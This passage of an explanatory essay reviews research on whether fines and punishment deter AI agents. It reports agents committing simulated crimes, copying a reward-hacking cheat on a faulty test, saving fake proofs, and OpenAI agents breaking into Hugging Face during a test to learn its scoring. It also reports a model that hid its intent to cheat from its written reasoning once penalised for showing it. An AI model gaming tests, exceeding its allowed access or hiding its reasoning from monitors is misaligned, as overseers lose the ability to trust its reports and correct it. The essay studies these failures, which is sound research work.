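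In five runs of each condition, agents committed 191 crimes with no enforcement, 267 with uncertain proof, 260 with certain proof, and none when software blocked them. One agent, Anchor, committed about 90% of all the crimes. Its profile included an instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its written reasoning it treated a report to the police as more conflict, not as a drawback. The other nine agents committed 39 crimes with no enforcement, 18 with uncertain proof, and 9 with certain proof, so punishment may well have deterred them.

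Victims reported few of these crimes, partly because they had to go to the police station. In a follow-up, they could report from anywhere, and the town where proof was certain had fewer crimes in four of five paired runs. But a punished agent typically committed its next crime one simulated hour later. Anchor received 54 of the 57 punishments, and offenders later attacked the agents who had reported them.

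Two of the researchers designed the protocol behind the signed records, so they have an interest in the result, though they registered their plans in advance and published every run. They tested only one model, which they chose because an earlier Grok model had produced the most violent town in someone else's experiment. When they had the organisation running the town cheat, all 55 of its false accusations were upheld, and the agents kept filing reports with it.

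Anchor's profile pushed it towards conflict, and real agents can also have motives other than profit. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. A rule that took away the financial profit from break-ins would not have affected this one, because it made no financial profit.

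Punishment can fail to make AI agents contribute more even when they are playing for tokens. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) uses a standard game in which four players each receive 20 tokens a round and decide how many to put in a shared pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to every player, so the group gains but the giver loses. Final-round contributions rise by about 12 tokens when people can punish those who give too little, but they fell slightly when AI agents could do so, whatever the size of the model.

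### Copying a cheat that the system rejected

Hearing about a punishment made Okamoto and colleagues' agents more honest, but such news can also show other agents how to cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which it could pass only by cheating. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to report any problem they couldn't solve.

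When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When a shared record showed that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% did. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw those cheats also cheated.

No money was at stake in these experiments, and no agent faced a fine of its own. The closest thing to a penalty was a line added to the record, which stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate, without giving an amount. Copying fell from 96% to 68%, but the line combined a reversal with a penalty, so their separate effects are unknown. The study therefore provides little evidence about how agents would respond to a large fine.

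It does suggest that agents respond strongly to what a system rewards. Just telling lone agents that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests led 44% of them to cheat. Rejecting a cheat removes that reward, but other agents can still see the working example, and Vaid suggests testing whether deleting it would help. Nothing on a public blockchain can be deleted, so every other agent can still read an exploit after it has been slashed or reversed.

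Warnings from honest teammates worked better than rejection, but only if they came early. When the record didn't show whether the system had accepted the cheat, 61 of 80 agents copied it. One warning cut this to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. Once the system had accepted the cheat, most agents ignored a warning.

The results again depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test all 84 times. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a good result on one test may not carry over to another.

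Cheating also spread in a Google DeepMind experiment with mathematical proofs. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that the platform automatically saved every proof it accepted to a shared library, so agents that went there for ideas picked up fake proofs.

### Whether a fine on the owner reaches the agent

In a real market the owner pays the fine, so it can affect the agent's behaviour only if someone puts it in the agent's instructions, trains the agent on it, or replaces the agent because of it.

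The market and purchasing experiments tested the first route. Their agents had instructions to make or save money for a company, and their prompts described the fines. This changed what many of them did, although they lost nothing themselves. An agent can't respond to a fine it never hears about, and it won't learn from being punished if it starts each job with no memory of the last.

Training agents on profit after fines, as Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues propose, could make the effect more lasting. But an agent may learn to avoid detection rather than the offence. Vaid cites an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which researchers penalised a model during training whenever its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. Under strong pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it.

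A fine can work even on an agent that ignores it if the agent's owner reacts, and the owner's reaction may matter most. Suppose a "likely" audit in the purchasing experiment means a 60% chance. Breaking the rule then saves $2,400 but costs $4,320 in expected fines, a net loss of $1,920. With the optional wording, Gemini breaks the rule 82% of the time, so it costs its owner about $1,570 per purchase on average. The owner could reword the rule as a command, which brought Gemini to full compliance under the same fine, or switch models, since overall compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% across models.

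But owners have to notice the problem. In the purchasing experiment, the agents' explanations mentioned the rule in 96% of violations, so anyone who read them could have noticed fairly easily. People may not look, however. Hyland-Wood and colleagues describe an Anthropic experiment in which Claude agents traded real goods for 69 employees. Employees with weaker agents got worse deals and didn't notice.

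An owner who profits from the harm has no reason to correct the agent unless the expected fine exceeds that profit.

### What simulated money can show

Simulated money substitutes for real money better in these experiments than it would in experiments on people. People know that play money buys nothing, but an AI agent receives both real and simulated dollars as numbers in a text and owns neither. The main worry is that a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Okamoto and colleagues tried to avoid this by setting their test in an ordinary workplace chat.

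Simulations in which a model plays a human criminal are less informative about how it would act as a trading agent. *Law in Silico* (2025) found that simulated crime rates fell as the punishment seemed more severe, but a model could produce that result just by repeating the common belief that punishment deters people.

The main thing missing from experiments with simulated money is the behaviour of the agents' owners. The sandwich bots on Ethereum and Solana had real money at stake and kept adapting to new rules, presumably because people rewrote them. In the simulated market, nobody could replace a firm's model after a bad month or instruct it to stay just below the program's thresholds.

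The firms also couldn't escape a fine, because the program deducted it from their profits and they couldn't take the money and come back under another name. In an open economy an agent often can, so the drop in severe collusion from 50% to 5.6% is probably close to the best that fines of this size could achieve there.
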